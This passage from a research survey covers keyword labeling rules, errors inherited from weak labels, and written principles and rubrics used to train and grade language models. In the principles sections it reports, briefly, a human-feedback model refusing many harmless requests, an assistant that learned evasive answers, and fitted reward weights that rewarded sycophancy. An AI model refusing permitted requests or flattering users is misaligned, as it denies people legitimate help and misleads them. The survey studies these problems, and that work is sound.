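Asking several people about each rule reduces this margin. *Adaptive Rule Discovery for Labeling Text Data* (2020), which introduced the Darwin system, assumes that three crowd workers judge each rule and the majority decides. At the mean of 8.3 seconds per Amazon rule, three verdicts would take about 25 seconds, which is close to the break-even point if only one person labels each review. The cost would still be low, as the researchers estimated that at 2 cents per verdict, only $7.20 would be enough to find more than 80% of the positive examples in most of their datasets.

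Boecking and colleagues found that people took an average of 8.8 seconds to judge a rule for labeling photographs, compared with 4.1 seconds to label one photograph. To check a rule, they had to look through up to 20 similar photographs, plus 15 others that the rule would also label. At those speeds, a rule saves time only if it replaces more than two labels. It may well do so, since one rule can label a large group of images, but the researchers describe the resulting classifiers only as competitive with active learning.

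*Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano, 2024) compared spending a fixed amount of human time on labeling individual examples with dividing it between labeling examples and judging rules. Dividing the time worked better, even when judging a rule was assumed to take up to nine times as long as labeling an example. With as few as ten questions to the human, the paper's method scored higher than existing active learning methods did with 100.

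Two features of their program, INTERVAL, may help to explain this. It asks the rater to label one example and then proposes rules that would give that example the same label, so the rater has just read a case to which each rule applies. It also proposes rules that are less literal than keywords. For instance, it can have a language model fill in the blank in "Overall, the experience is ___" after a restaurant review, and label the review negative if one of the model's top suggestions is "terrible". Such a rule can apply to a review with no obviously negative word, such as one that ends "I won't go back".

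### Costs outside the verdicts

These totals exclude the time spent choosing a rule family before the first question, which Boecking and colleagues say requires a domain expert. They used one family for all their text datasets, which spread that work across them. For an unfamiliar kind of data, the choice could take hours. Judging rules saved more than six hours on IMDB but 75 minutes on Amazon, so an afternoon spent designing a family would cancel the Amazon saving unless the team used the family again.

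A team without labels would also have to find the four fairly accurate rules that the program needs at the start. Labelling 100 reviews for each of the four rules would take about 69 minutes at the mean speed for Amazon, which would use up nearly all the time saved, and each estimate of a rule's accuracy would still have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. A team would probably start with a few obviously good words and hope they worked equally well. The label model also requires the share of reviews that are positive. The researchers assumed they knew this share, although there are methods for estimating it.

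Boecking and colleagues also chose easy tasks that most English speakers could judge. In the text study with real people, both tasks were to tell positive reviews from negative ones. English has hundreds of words for praise and complaint, and most mean much the same in any review. Tasks like spotting sarcasm or a weak argument have no such vocabulary, so a program could list thousands of keywords without finding 200 worth approving.

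Rules also save less time on small datasets. In *DALL*, nine people wrote rules for 370 restaurant reviews and another nine labelled the same reviews one by one. The rule writers' accuracy rose sharply at first, then more slowly, and ended clearly below the labellers'. Writing rules is harder than approving them, which may explain part of this result. But at the mean speed for Amazon reviews, one person could label all 370 in about an hour, so rules could save little time. In a later test on news articles, people with only the rule-writing tools said the system often showed them articles their rules already covered.

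### How often people are right about a rule

The evidence that people judge rules more reliably than examples is weaker than the evidence that they judge rules faster. Boecking and colleagues compared people's verdicts with the true accuracy of each rule and report few mistakes, but they give no error rate to compare with the 2% and 9% for reviews. They also trained classifiers on the verdicts of a simulated rater who approved every rule that was at least 70% accurate. After about 100 verdicts, the classifiers trained on human verdicts did nearly as well. The human mistakes therefore had little effect on the classifiers, but this doesn't show how many mistakes people made.

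The people judging rules also had an easier question than people who label reviews, who have to get each particular review right. They were asked only whether a rule would beat chance, so they could be right about a rule without knowing whether it was 60% or 95% accurate. A random selection of the film-review rules they approved includes "decent" and "reason" as signs of a negative review, and "light" and "art" as signs of a positive one. These rules may well beat chance, though probably not by much.

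A correct verdict on a rule can therefore still produce many wrong labels. People made mistakes on only about 2% of Amazon reviews, so a keyword rule would need to be more than 98% accurate to improve on them, and few single words are that reliable. On this dataset, rules almost certainly produced less accurate labels than people would have, but far more of them per hour of work. This can be worthwhile for training a classifier, which can average out many unrelated errors. Rules would be a poor way to label a test set, because developers would be measuring the classifier against wrong answers.

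Karamanolakis and colleagues analysed six datasets with rules written by experts, trying more than 1,000 combinations of rules and training methods on each. They found that the accuracy of the rules mattered more than their coverage for training a good classifier. Asking people only whether a rule beats chance doesn't show how accurate it is, which is the information that would help most. Researchers could instead ask raters whether a rule is right "usually" or "almost always", but their answers would probably contain more mistakes.

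Raters can also agree without being accurate, because people who share a language and a set of associations can choose the same wrong words. Raghavan and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.68 for judgements of words, which is usually considered substantial. On the task of telling cars from motorcycles it was 0.74, but only 54% of the words that people marked as relevant were in the top 20.

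One of their participants shows how a person might judge rules better than examples. This person had no background in finance and often confused stories about company earnings with stories about acquisitions, but still found 14 of the 20 most predictive words for earnings, with five false alarms. Participants only had to judge whether a word helps to separate the classes, so they could answer without knowing which class it indicated. A rater who approves a labelling function also needs to know the class, so the advantage may not fully apply.

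### Whether people approve what is accurate or what sounds plausible

A rater who doesn't know how a word is used in the data has to guess from the word alone. In the study by Raghavan and colleagues, "ct" was a strong sign of a story about earnings, because it stands for "cents" in reports of company results. One participant rejected it and realised what it meant only after reading the documents. The four sample reviews that Boecking and colleagues offered with each rule would help with an unfamiliar abbreviation, but they are too few to give much information about accuracy. A rule that is right half the time has about a 31% chance of being right on at least three of four random reviews.

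It is hard to tell from approval rates whether people are judging accuracy or plausibility. In *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026), a language model wrote rules for telling apart easily confused categories in data from Flipkart, an online retailer. The three authors each reviewed 50 of these rules alongside example queries from both categories, and accepted 87.3% on average. If they accepted every correct rule and no incorrect ones, 87.3% of the rules were correct. But if they accepted 95% of the correct rules and 60% of the incorrect ones, only 78% were correct. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to include rules they already know to be incorrect. The reviewers were also judging the output of their own system, although they recommend that domain experts approve the rules before any high-stakes use.

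Studies of people who review other kinds of machine proposals suggest that lenient approval is a risk. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 annotators on subjective tasks, where several answers can be reasonable. Some annotators saw a label suggested by a language model before choosing their own. The suggestions made them more confident but not faster, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers tested language models against those labels, the models appeared more accurate than when tested against labels people had chosen unaided. A language model's accuracy could be similarly overstated if it proposed rules, people accepted most of them, and developers then tested the same model against the resulting labels.

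Looking for evidence doesn't always correct a first impression. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 people answered difficult questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw a language model's answer to each question, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards, they were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. So was a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that finding support for any part of an answer made people more confident in all of it.

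In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed similar questions with a model. Their accuracy rose to 71%, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. Half the people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on questions the model got wrong. People who judge rules might benefit in the same way from seeing cases where a rule fails alongside cases where it works.

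None of these participants judged keyword rules, which are much simpler than legal questions and come with no argument in their favour. The risk is probably greater when a language model writes a rule in fluent prose and gives reasons for it. But even with keywords, a rater can come to expect that the machine is usually right. In the text study by Boecking and colleagues, the program kept choosing rules that the person was likely to approve, and a person who has approved most of the last 50 rules may look less carefully at the next one.

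### When a language model can label the examples

Language models weaken the case for keyword rules most on the tasks where rules saved the most time. Lambert estimates that a verdict from an AI model costs less than a cent, so a model could label all 25,000 IMDB training reviews for less than $250 without any human verdicts. Judging 200 rules takes a person only 20 minutes, but the rules leave some reviews unlabelled and often mislabel the others. In the *DALL* study, even GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, labelled the 370 restaurant reviews about as accurately as people working by hand.

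Keyword rules still have some advantages. A model has to read every example, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and *DALL* notes that this can be slow for large datasets. A computer can search millions of documents for a word at almost no cost. It is also easy to see why a keyword rule gave a particular label, which may matter more than price if somebody has to defend the result.

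The larger change is in which judgements developers need people to make. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels a chosen level of precision requires when cheap model ratings are also available. The paper accepts replacing human judgement with model ratings where the stakes are low and the quality being measured is well defined, as with the sentiment of a film review. It argues that expert ratings should remain the standard for judgements that involve values, such as whether a response is safe or suitable for someone in a mental health crisis.

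The timed experiments on rules provide little evidence about judgements of that second kind. Their raters looked for words that signal a topic, a field in an advertisement or a favourable review, but a list of keywords can't determine whether a response is safe. For such tasks, a developer could ask experts to approve a written standard for a model to apply, or have them spend the same hours labelling a sample of responses. None of these experiments compared those two uses of experts' time, and the seconds people needed to judge "unwatchable" are a poor guide to how long they would need to judge a paragraph about safety.

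## The errors that labels inherit from rules

Whether to accept less accurate labels in order to get more of them depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. A classifier can learn well from one dataset with a tenth of its labels wrong and badly from another with the same error rate.

### What an error rate leaves out

A random labeling error is equally likely on any example, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. A systematic error depends on the content of the example, so similar examples get the same wrong label.

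Random errors do surprisingly little harm if there is enough data. Suppose that a share p of the reviews of some kind are truly positive, and that a fraction ε of all labels flip at random. The share labelled positive is then

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If random errors flip each label with the same probability, below one half, the more common label for each kind of review stays the same, and a classifier with enough examples can still learn it. A systematic error can reverse the more common label for one kind of review, and collecting more data with the same rule will only repeat the error.

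Rules can also leave gaps in coverage. A set of labels can have a low error rate because the rules abstain on whole kinds of example. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, used word lists to collect Bluesky posts about suicide and distress. They point out that their data may be missing posts that express distress in words not on the lists.

Probabilistic labels also need to be calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often the labels are right. About 90% of the reviews that a label model marks as 90% likely to be negative should be negative. Overconfident labels do extra harm because the classifier learns most from the labels with the highest probabilities.

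### The same 900 errors from raters and from a rule

Take 10,000 film reviews, of which 900 have the wrong label. If raters cause the errors, and each rater independently gets 9% of reviews wrong, a developer can have three raters label every review and take the majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.09² × 0.91 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.023

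That leaves about 230 wrong labels, and five raters would leave about 60. Real raters would do somewhat worse, because a sarcastic review is likely to mislead several of them at once.

Now suppose that one approved rule, "contains 'bad', so negative", causes all 900 errors. The word appears in 3,000 of the reviews, and the rule labels 2,100 of them correctly. The other 900 are favourable reviews of crime and action films that mention the bad guys. (The figures are invented, but "bad" was among the ten words that people most often approved for negative film reviews in the study by Boecking and colleagues.) The error rate is still 9% for the whole collection, but it is 100% for favourable reviews that mention bad guys. If two more raters applied the same rule by hand, they would make the same 900 errors. If they judged the rule instead, they would probably approve it, and rightly, since its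 accuracy is well above chance.

Errors can enter at three points, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Source of error | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The rater misjudges the rule | A rater approves a word that is right less than half the time | More raters, or more sample reviews |
| The rule is wrong on some cases | "Bad" in a review that praises a film's bad guys | A narrower rule |
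| The label model weighs the rules badly | Two near-identical rules outvote a more accurate one | A label model that detects correlated rules |

### Rules that are accurate for a reason that may not last

Boecking and colleagues also tested their method on telling two occupations apart from short biographies. Their simulated rater had access to each rule's true accuracy, so it could not misjudge a rule. The ten words it approved most often for each occupation still included "saint" for physicians, as opposed to professors, and "born" for painters, as opposed to architects.

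The word "born" presumably distinguishes painters from architects because painters' biographies tend to give a birthplace while architects' biographies describe a firm, and "saint" indicates physicians because many hospitals are named after saints. Both words correlate with the right answer in these data without being part of what makes it right. Applied to the staff of Saint Louis University, the "saint" rule would label many professors as physicians. In an encyclopedia that gives everyone's date of birth, "born" would appear in nearly every architect's entry, so the rule's accuracy would fall to about 50% if there were equal numbers of painters and architects.

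Measuring accuracy on the original biographies can't reveal this weakness, because the rules are accurate there. A person might do better than the simulated rater by rejecting "saint" as irrelevant to medicine, but Boecking and colleagues believe that real users would make distinctions very similar to the simulated rater's. A person would also have reason to accept "saint", because the question was only whether a rule beats chance, and this one does.

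*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a classifier can do with correlates that would be missing in real use. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether claims in UK employment tribunals had succeeded, using summaries of the facts in each judgment. A litigant would want the prediction before the judgment, but judges write up the facts after deciding, and phrases such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the result. A language model picked out 200 revealing phrases from the 5,000 used by the best of the simpler classifiers. A classifier trained on those 200 alone had a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the possible outcomes) of 56.1, compared with 62.3 for all 5,000. Law PhD students who saw the same summaries scored about 51.

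When the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the classifier, its score fell only to 61.6, which suggests that the rest of the text also contains useful evidence. However, the list was rough, as a law professor agreed with the language model on only 53% of a sample of 30. The remaining text also came from judges who already knew the outcome, so part of the 61.6 may depend on clues missing from the list.

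### Rules that repeat one another

Correlated rules make labels overconfident when the label model treats the rules as independent. Suppose a rule is right 80% of the time and is the only one to vote on a review. The label model should give its label a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If a developer adds an exact copy of the rule, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 94%. A second copy raises it to 98%. The labels are still right only 80% of the time, but they have more influence on the classifier, and the copies together can outvote a better rule.

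*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) describes a case of this. One team had paired every rule about the words in a sentence with a rule about their dictionary forms. A word and its dictionary form were often identical, and the duplication significantly reduced performance. The paper also presents a method that estimates such correlations from the rules' votes. To test it, the researchers took the task of finding chemicals that cause diseases and added correlated rules that voted at random. The method detected the dependence and stopped the random rules from outvoting the real ones.

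*End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021) reports a harsher test on film reviews. The researchers took a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "excellent", which was right 80% of the time, and made a bad version that also labels every other review negative. When they added duplicates of this version to the 12 ordinary rules, label models that assume the rules are independent did significantly worse. The paper's own method, which trains the label model and the classifier together, was much less affected.

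Varied evidence helps too. In Zhou and colleagues' audit of database benchmarks, removing any one kind of evidence lowered their system's F1 score, by up to 0.044. The validated setting may reduce this variety because it favours rules that resemble earlier successes.

### Classifiers that copy their rules and classifiers that outgrow them

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) compared how random errors and errors from labeling rules affect BERT, a pretrained language model. With 70% of the labels on English news articles wrong at random, accuracy fell by only about 10%. There were four topics, so the right label (30%) was still more common than any single wrong one (about 23%). Another test used short news texts in Hausa, a West African language, labeled by rules such as a list of African countries and capitals for the topic "Africa". About half of these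 labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. The comparison is not entirely fair, since there were 108,000 English training examples and only 2,045 in Hausa.

A likely reason for the difference is how closely BERT fitted each kind of wrong label. Partway through training, it had fitted random wrong labels much less closely than right ones, so the random errors stood out. It learned wrong labels from rules at a similar rate to the right ones, which made these errors harder to distinguish. Methods for handling noisy labels improved accuracy on the rule-made labels by less than 1.5%.

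A classifier can still do better than the rules that labelled its training data. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) labels IMDB reviews using two words, "incredible" for positive and "horrible" for negative. A classifier that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by giving a large weight to each of the two words and ignoring all the others. It then repeats every mistake in the labels and cannot classify reviews that contain neither word. The paper avoids this by training a simple classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. The table gives the error rates, using the worst of five training runs for the classifier.

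| True class | Rules' labels | Classifier, same reviews | Classifier, reviews no rule labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The classifier corrected most of the rules' mistakes on negative reviews, but it did no better than the rules on positive reviews. The rules mislabeled a third of the positive reviews because "horrible" appeared in them more often than "incredible".

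Lang and colleagues explain the difference by looking at paraphrases. Suppose a favourable review describes "a horrible crime, brilliantly filmed" and gets a negative label. A paraphrase that replaces "horrible" and adds "incredible" would get the right one. A classifier that treats paraphrases alike can't fit both labels, so if mislabelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours, fitting the mistakes means getting many other reviews wrong. Let α be the rules' error rate on one class, d the share of reviews on which the classifier disagrees with the rules, and c a measure of how closely the mislabelled reviews are connected to correctly labelled ones. For a classifier that treats all paraphrases alike and fits the rules' labels fairly well, the theorem gives

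classifier's error rate ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

For negative reviews, α was 0.11, d was 0.12 and c was 0.85, which gives a limit of 9%, below the rules' error rate. For positive reviews, the values were 0.33, 0.29 and 0.50, which gives a limit of 37%. Under the theorem, that limit is high enough for the classifier to do worse than its rules, and it did.

More pretraining makes a classifier less likely to copy its rules' mistakes. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained three versions of the language model RoBERTa on labels from rules. The versions pretrained on 1 million and 10 million words learned the rules' labels faster than the true ones and struggled to outperform the rules. Early in training, the version pretrained on 100 billion words agreed more with the true labels than with the rules' labels, although it was trained only on the rules' labels. With longer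 training, it increasingly reproduced the rules' mistakes. Developers therefore need to stop training at the right moment, which is hard to identify without some correct labels.

Theoretical work on one model learning from another finds a similar pattern. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, the learner can filter out much of its teacher's random variation but keeps the teacher's blind spots. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that the most accurate source of labels is not always the best to learn from, since a learner may filter out one source's errors and inherit another's. The ranking of rules by accuracy and coverage that follows from Theorem 3.1 does not account for this difference between errors.

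### Errors that fall on small groups

Systematic errors are easiest to miss when they affect a small group of people. Suppose 5% of the reviews containing "sick" come from writers who use it as praise, and the rest from writers who mean disgust. The rule "contains 'sick', so negative" is 95% accurate, but it mislabels every review from the smaller group.

The errors from a single instruction can be very one-sided. Chhetri and colleagues had a language model label posts according to a written definition, then had two people check a sample. For suicidal thoughts, the model agreed with the people on 89% of 276 posts, but it missed 29 of the 65 posts that expressed such thoughts and wrongly flagged only two others. For mental distress more broadly, its errors went the other way. It missed only one of 43 genuine disclosures, but 110 of the 152 posts it flagged were something else, such as advocacy,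 metaphor or remarks about other people.

The researchers then trained classifiers on the language model's labels. As they acknowledge, the classifiers' cross-validation scores measure agreement with those labels, not with the truth. A classifier that missed the same suicidal posts as the language model would still score well.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies the same danger in images. One of its test sets, Waterbirds, mostly shows water birds against water, so a model can learn to recognise the background and fail on the few water birds on land. The paper proposes retraining the stronger model on the examples it is most confident about, with a penalty that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The retrained model could still do badly on a small group if few of its members are among those examples, so developers would still need correct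 labels for the group to check the result.

### Rules compared with a small set of correct labels

If developers need some correct labels anyway, they could train on those directly. Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this and found that published methods for learning from rules had relied on correctly labelled examples to choose settings, such as when to stop training. Without any correct labels, the methods did no better than the rules. Training directly on ten correct examples per class beat a leading rule-based method on three of four text classification datasets.

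One of those three was IMDB, where ten per class means 20 reviews. At the mean speed Boecking and colleagues measured, a person could label them in about eight minutes, less than half the time it took to judge 200 rules. The two studies used different rules, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it still greatly weakens the case for judging keyword rules on film reviews when a pretrained model is available.

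Zhang and colleagues replied that the usual test datasets are too easy. On four of six existing datasets, fewer than 200 correct labels were enough to match training that also used rules. It took more than 1,000 on two harder datasets, which involved sorting banking queries into 77 types and products into 31 categories. But 1,000 labels is only about 13 for each type of banking query. When labels are counted per class, the two papers' findings differ less than their titles suggest. Rules seem most useful when there are many classes or when each label needs an expert's time.

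Developers can also train on the rules' labels first and then on the correct ones. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, this method matched or beat more elaborate ones. It worked best when about half of the correct labels contradicted the rules, and much less well when over 70% agreed with them. The benefit of starting with rules shrank as the number of correct labels grew. With 50 correct labels per class, or 500 correctly labeled sentences for tasks of finding names in text, the benefit was less than 1% on six of eight datasets.

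### Tracing and correcting a rule's mistakes

Defenders of rules can reply that systematic errors are easier to fix than scattered ones. In the example of the 900 errors, someone who notices the problem with "bad guys" can change the rule so that it abstains on that phrase, which withdraws all 900 wrong labels at once. One person would have to reread all 10,000 reviews to find 900 scattered errors, which would take more than 67 hours at the mean speed for IMDB.

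Some evidence suggests that editing rules works. Zhang and colleagues revised rules for finding relations between chemicals and proteins in scientific abstracts. They changed the keywords and made seven of the rules depend on how far apart the two names were. The share of correct labels rose from 55% to 63%, while coverage fell from 86% to 81%. Developers would now need about 1,600 correct labels to match the rules' F1, up from 800, though the improvement in accuracy was smaller. The revision took several edits and advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, and more than a third of the labels were still wrong. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) uses a small number of labelled examples to guide such repairs.

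Editing rules fixes only the mistakes that somebody notices, and a rater who has approved the "saint" rule has no reason to reconsider it until the data change. Developers can trace a training label to the rules that voted for it, but they can't trace a classifier's prediction to particular rules when no rule covers the review. After editing a rule, they have to retrain the classifier and check whether the mistake is gone.

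Raters' errors can also be systematic. In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, the less consistent raters tended to score harm lower, and this bias doesn't come from a written rule that someone could edit.

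## Written principles and rubrics as the thing people approve

Developers judge qualities such as the safety of a chatbot's answer by writing a rule in prose and having a language model apply it. A model asked to pick the less harmful of two answers can label every pair, but unlike a keyword search, it has to interpret the word "harmful". A written principle can therefore have almost complete coverage, but its accuracy depends partly on the model that applies it.

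### Ten principles in place of harm labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without human labels for harm. The standard method used tens of thousands of human preference labels, and the researchers point out that nobody can read that many and work out how they affect a model. They replaced the labels for harm with about ten principles and kept the human labels for helpfulness.

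Training had two stages. In the first, a model that had learned only to be helpful answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The model then criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it to address the criticism. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app, criticises this advice as an invasion of privacy, and then advises against the idea. The researchers repeated these steps with randomly chosen principles and trained a model on the final versions.

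In the second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model chose the better one according to a principle. Each choice has the same form as a rater's label, so the researchers could combine these choices with human labels for helpfulness and continue with the standard method.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human harm labels. Part of this improvement may come from a change in the judging standard rather than from using principles. In the earlier project, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the assistant had learned to avoid controversial questions. This time, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, a standard that the old labels did not reflect. But the researchers could adopt that standard by rewording a few sentences, whereas the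 older method would have needed new labels.

### Narrower rules for a grader

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves a lot to the model's discretion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI method that leaves much less. They wanted to avoid a problem that also affects human raters given vague instructions. In one experiment, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

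The researchers broke their safety policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology". Rules then grade the combinations. If the model should refuse a request, an ideal answer declines without judging the user, a less good one declines but scolds, and an unacceptable one complies. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true, and the program works out the probability of each grade. These probabilities, φ₁ to φ_N, enter the reward with weights w:

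total reward = score from a helpfulness reward model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each type of response had about 20 such terms. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write answers of known quality, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer that complied. The rules already determined the right order, so nobody had to rank the answers by hand.

The researchers still labeled some examples by hand. They marked which propositions were true of 518 answers and used these labels to improve the grader's instructions. By comparison, Sparrow, an earlier system with written rules, relied on more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people. Accuracy on the 518 answers depended heavily on which model did the grading. The smallest of four models judged 43.8% of the propositions correctly, which is worse than chance, while the largest judged 93.6% correctly.

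The model trained with these rules scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback about safety. The two were about equally safe, but the human-feedback model refused many more harmless requests. It also scored below a model trained only to be helpful (95.8). In this case, detailed rules worked better than human labels mainly because they made clear when the model should not refuse.

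### Scoring an answer by a rubric

A safety policy can cover many requests because it treats them by type. Medical and scientific questions are harder to cover this way, since each has its own correct answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, therefore used a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 scientific ones. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers to the questions. The score of a response is

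score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

where cⱼ is 1 if the verifier decides that the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding a likely mistake have a weight of 0.9.

One of the rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the doctor should give only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. In an invented example, Response A uses the patient's data correctly, calculates 780 mEq and recommends the whole amount. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk of giving more, but shows no calculation.

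| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains what the measured acidity implies | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
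| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Response A scores 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32 and Response B scores 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. But a lenient verifier might give Response A credit for showing its steps, even though it never mentions the lower dose. Its score would then be 0.45, almost as high as Response B's, although it recommends five times the safe amount. A doctor who read the seven criteria one by one could reasonably approve all of them, because the problem only appears in the total, where a dangerous dose loses no more points than a missing formula.

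Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the verifier the whole rubric and having it give a single rating from 1 to 10. This trained better models than the weighted sum did. On HealthBench, a medical test that uses rubrics written by physicians, a small model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on ratings given without a rubric.

A further experiment on HealthBench compared sources of rubrics. Training on rubrics written by people gave a score of 34.8%. Rubrics written by a language model gave 35.9% when it had reference answers and 32.0% when it didn't. Training with a judge that had the reference answer but no rubric gave 31.7%. Having a reference answer when writing the rubric therefore mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote it. Experts who have little time might contribute as much by checking reference answers as by writing rubrics.

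### From a published constitution to a score

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models is far more detailed than the 2022 list of ten principles. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) describes it as one of the few public documents in which a developer sets out how its models should behave across a broad range of situations, and cites OpenAI's as another. Lambert reports that Anthropic still trains its models with constitutional AI. But even a detailed constitution leaves open how strongly to reward each behaviour and what to do when two principles conflict.

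Gaebler and colleagues show how much a developer has to add to a constitution before it can be used to score responses. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, they turned Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scale and instructions for the grader. Some principles needed more than one criterion. For instance, feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so they scored the two faults separately. For other principles, the grader had to see more than one response. A model that agrees with a user may be flattering the user or may hold the same view, so the grader also looks at how the model responds when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion.

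To weight the criteria, the researchers then selected 89 that were relevant to their experiments, had models rank responses with guidance from the constitution, and fitted weights that predicted the rankings. Changing a few of these weights changed the trained models considerably. When the researchers increased the weight on conservative arguments and reduced the weight on liberal ones, all three models they tested moved to the right, even on topics left out of the training. A higher weight on fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful. Identically worded criteria can therefore produce models with different politics and attitudes to risk, so people who approve only the wording have not approved the labels.

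Explicit weights have the advantage that people can inspect them too. Gaebler and colleagues found that their fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. After they corrected this, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions. The same fault would have been much harder to find in an ordinary reward model, which gives a score without reasons.

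### Principles that a machine proposes

In the keyword experiments, people judged rules that a program had proposed. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do something similar with prose. They start with pairs of responses for which people have already chosen the better one, and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to the same choices. Formally, they look for the constitution c that maximises

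agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

where p₀ is the set of original choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices that model M makes when it follows c, and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model looks at each pair and the choice that somebody made, and proposes principles that might explain it.
2. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
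3. It picks one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each of these principles to all the pairs. For each pair, it chooses a response or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that rarely apply or that don't help to reproduce the original choices. It ranks the rest by the number of right choices minus the number of wrong ones, and keeps the top n.

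The ranking in the last step is equivalent to the one Boecking and colleagues used for keyword rules, (2α − 1) × coverage. The result is a list that a person can read and edit.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from the AlpacaEval dataset, learning principles from 65 pairs and testing them on 65 others. A model given the principles matched people's choices about as often as the same model without them. Most people's preferences were probably close to what the model had already learned, so this result is weak evidence about the quality of the principles. For a harder test, the researchers reversed every choice. A model given principles learned from the reversed data agreed with 66% of the reversed choices, compared with 27% for a model without them. With 324 pairs for learning and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

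The principles clearly captured something about the reversed choices. The constitutions were more informative to read than a single crude instruction to always pick the opposite of the model's usual choice, but they were less accurate. A model following that instruction would have agreed with about 73% of the reversed choices in the first test and 66% in the second.

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) tested the same method on three kinds of data and compared it with an irrelevant constitution, which included principles such as preferring cats to dogs.

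| Data | Extracted principles | Irrelevant principles |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs based on five known principles | 92% | 63% |
| Pairs with a large difference in rated quality | 71% | 47% |
| Ordinary comparisons of harmlessness | 61% | 57% |

On the ordinary comparisons, the extracted principles improved agreement by only about four percentage points. Henneking and Beger note that even people struggle to guess the preferred response in this dataset, because the two responses are often very similar. They also found that many proposed principles were too specific, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. Their improved version of the method raised agreement to 76% on the pairs with a large difference in quality, but made almost no difference on the ordinary comparisons.

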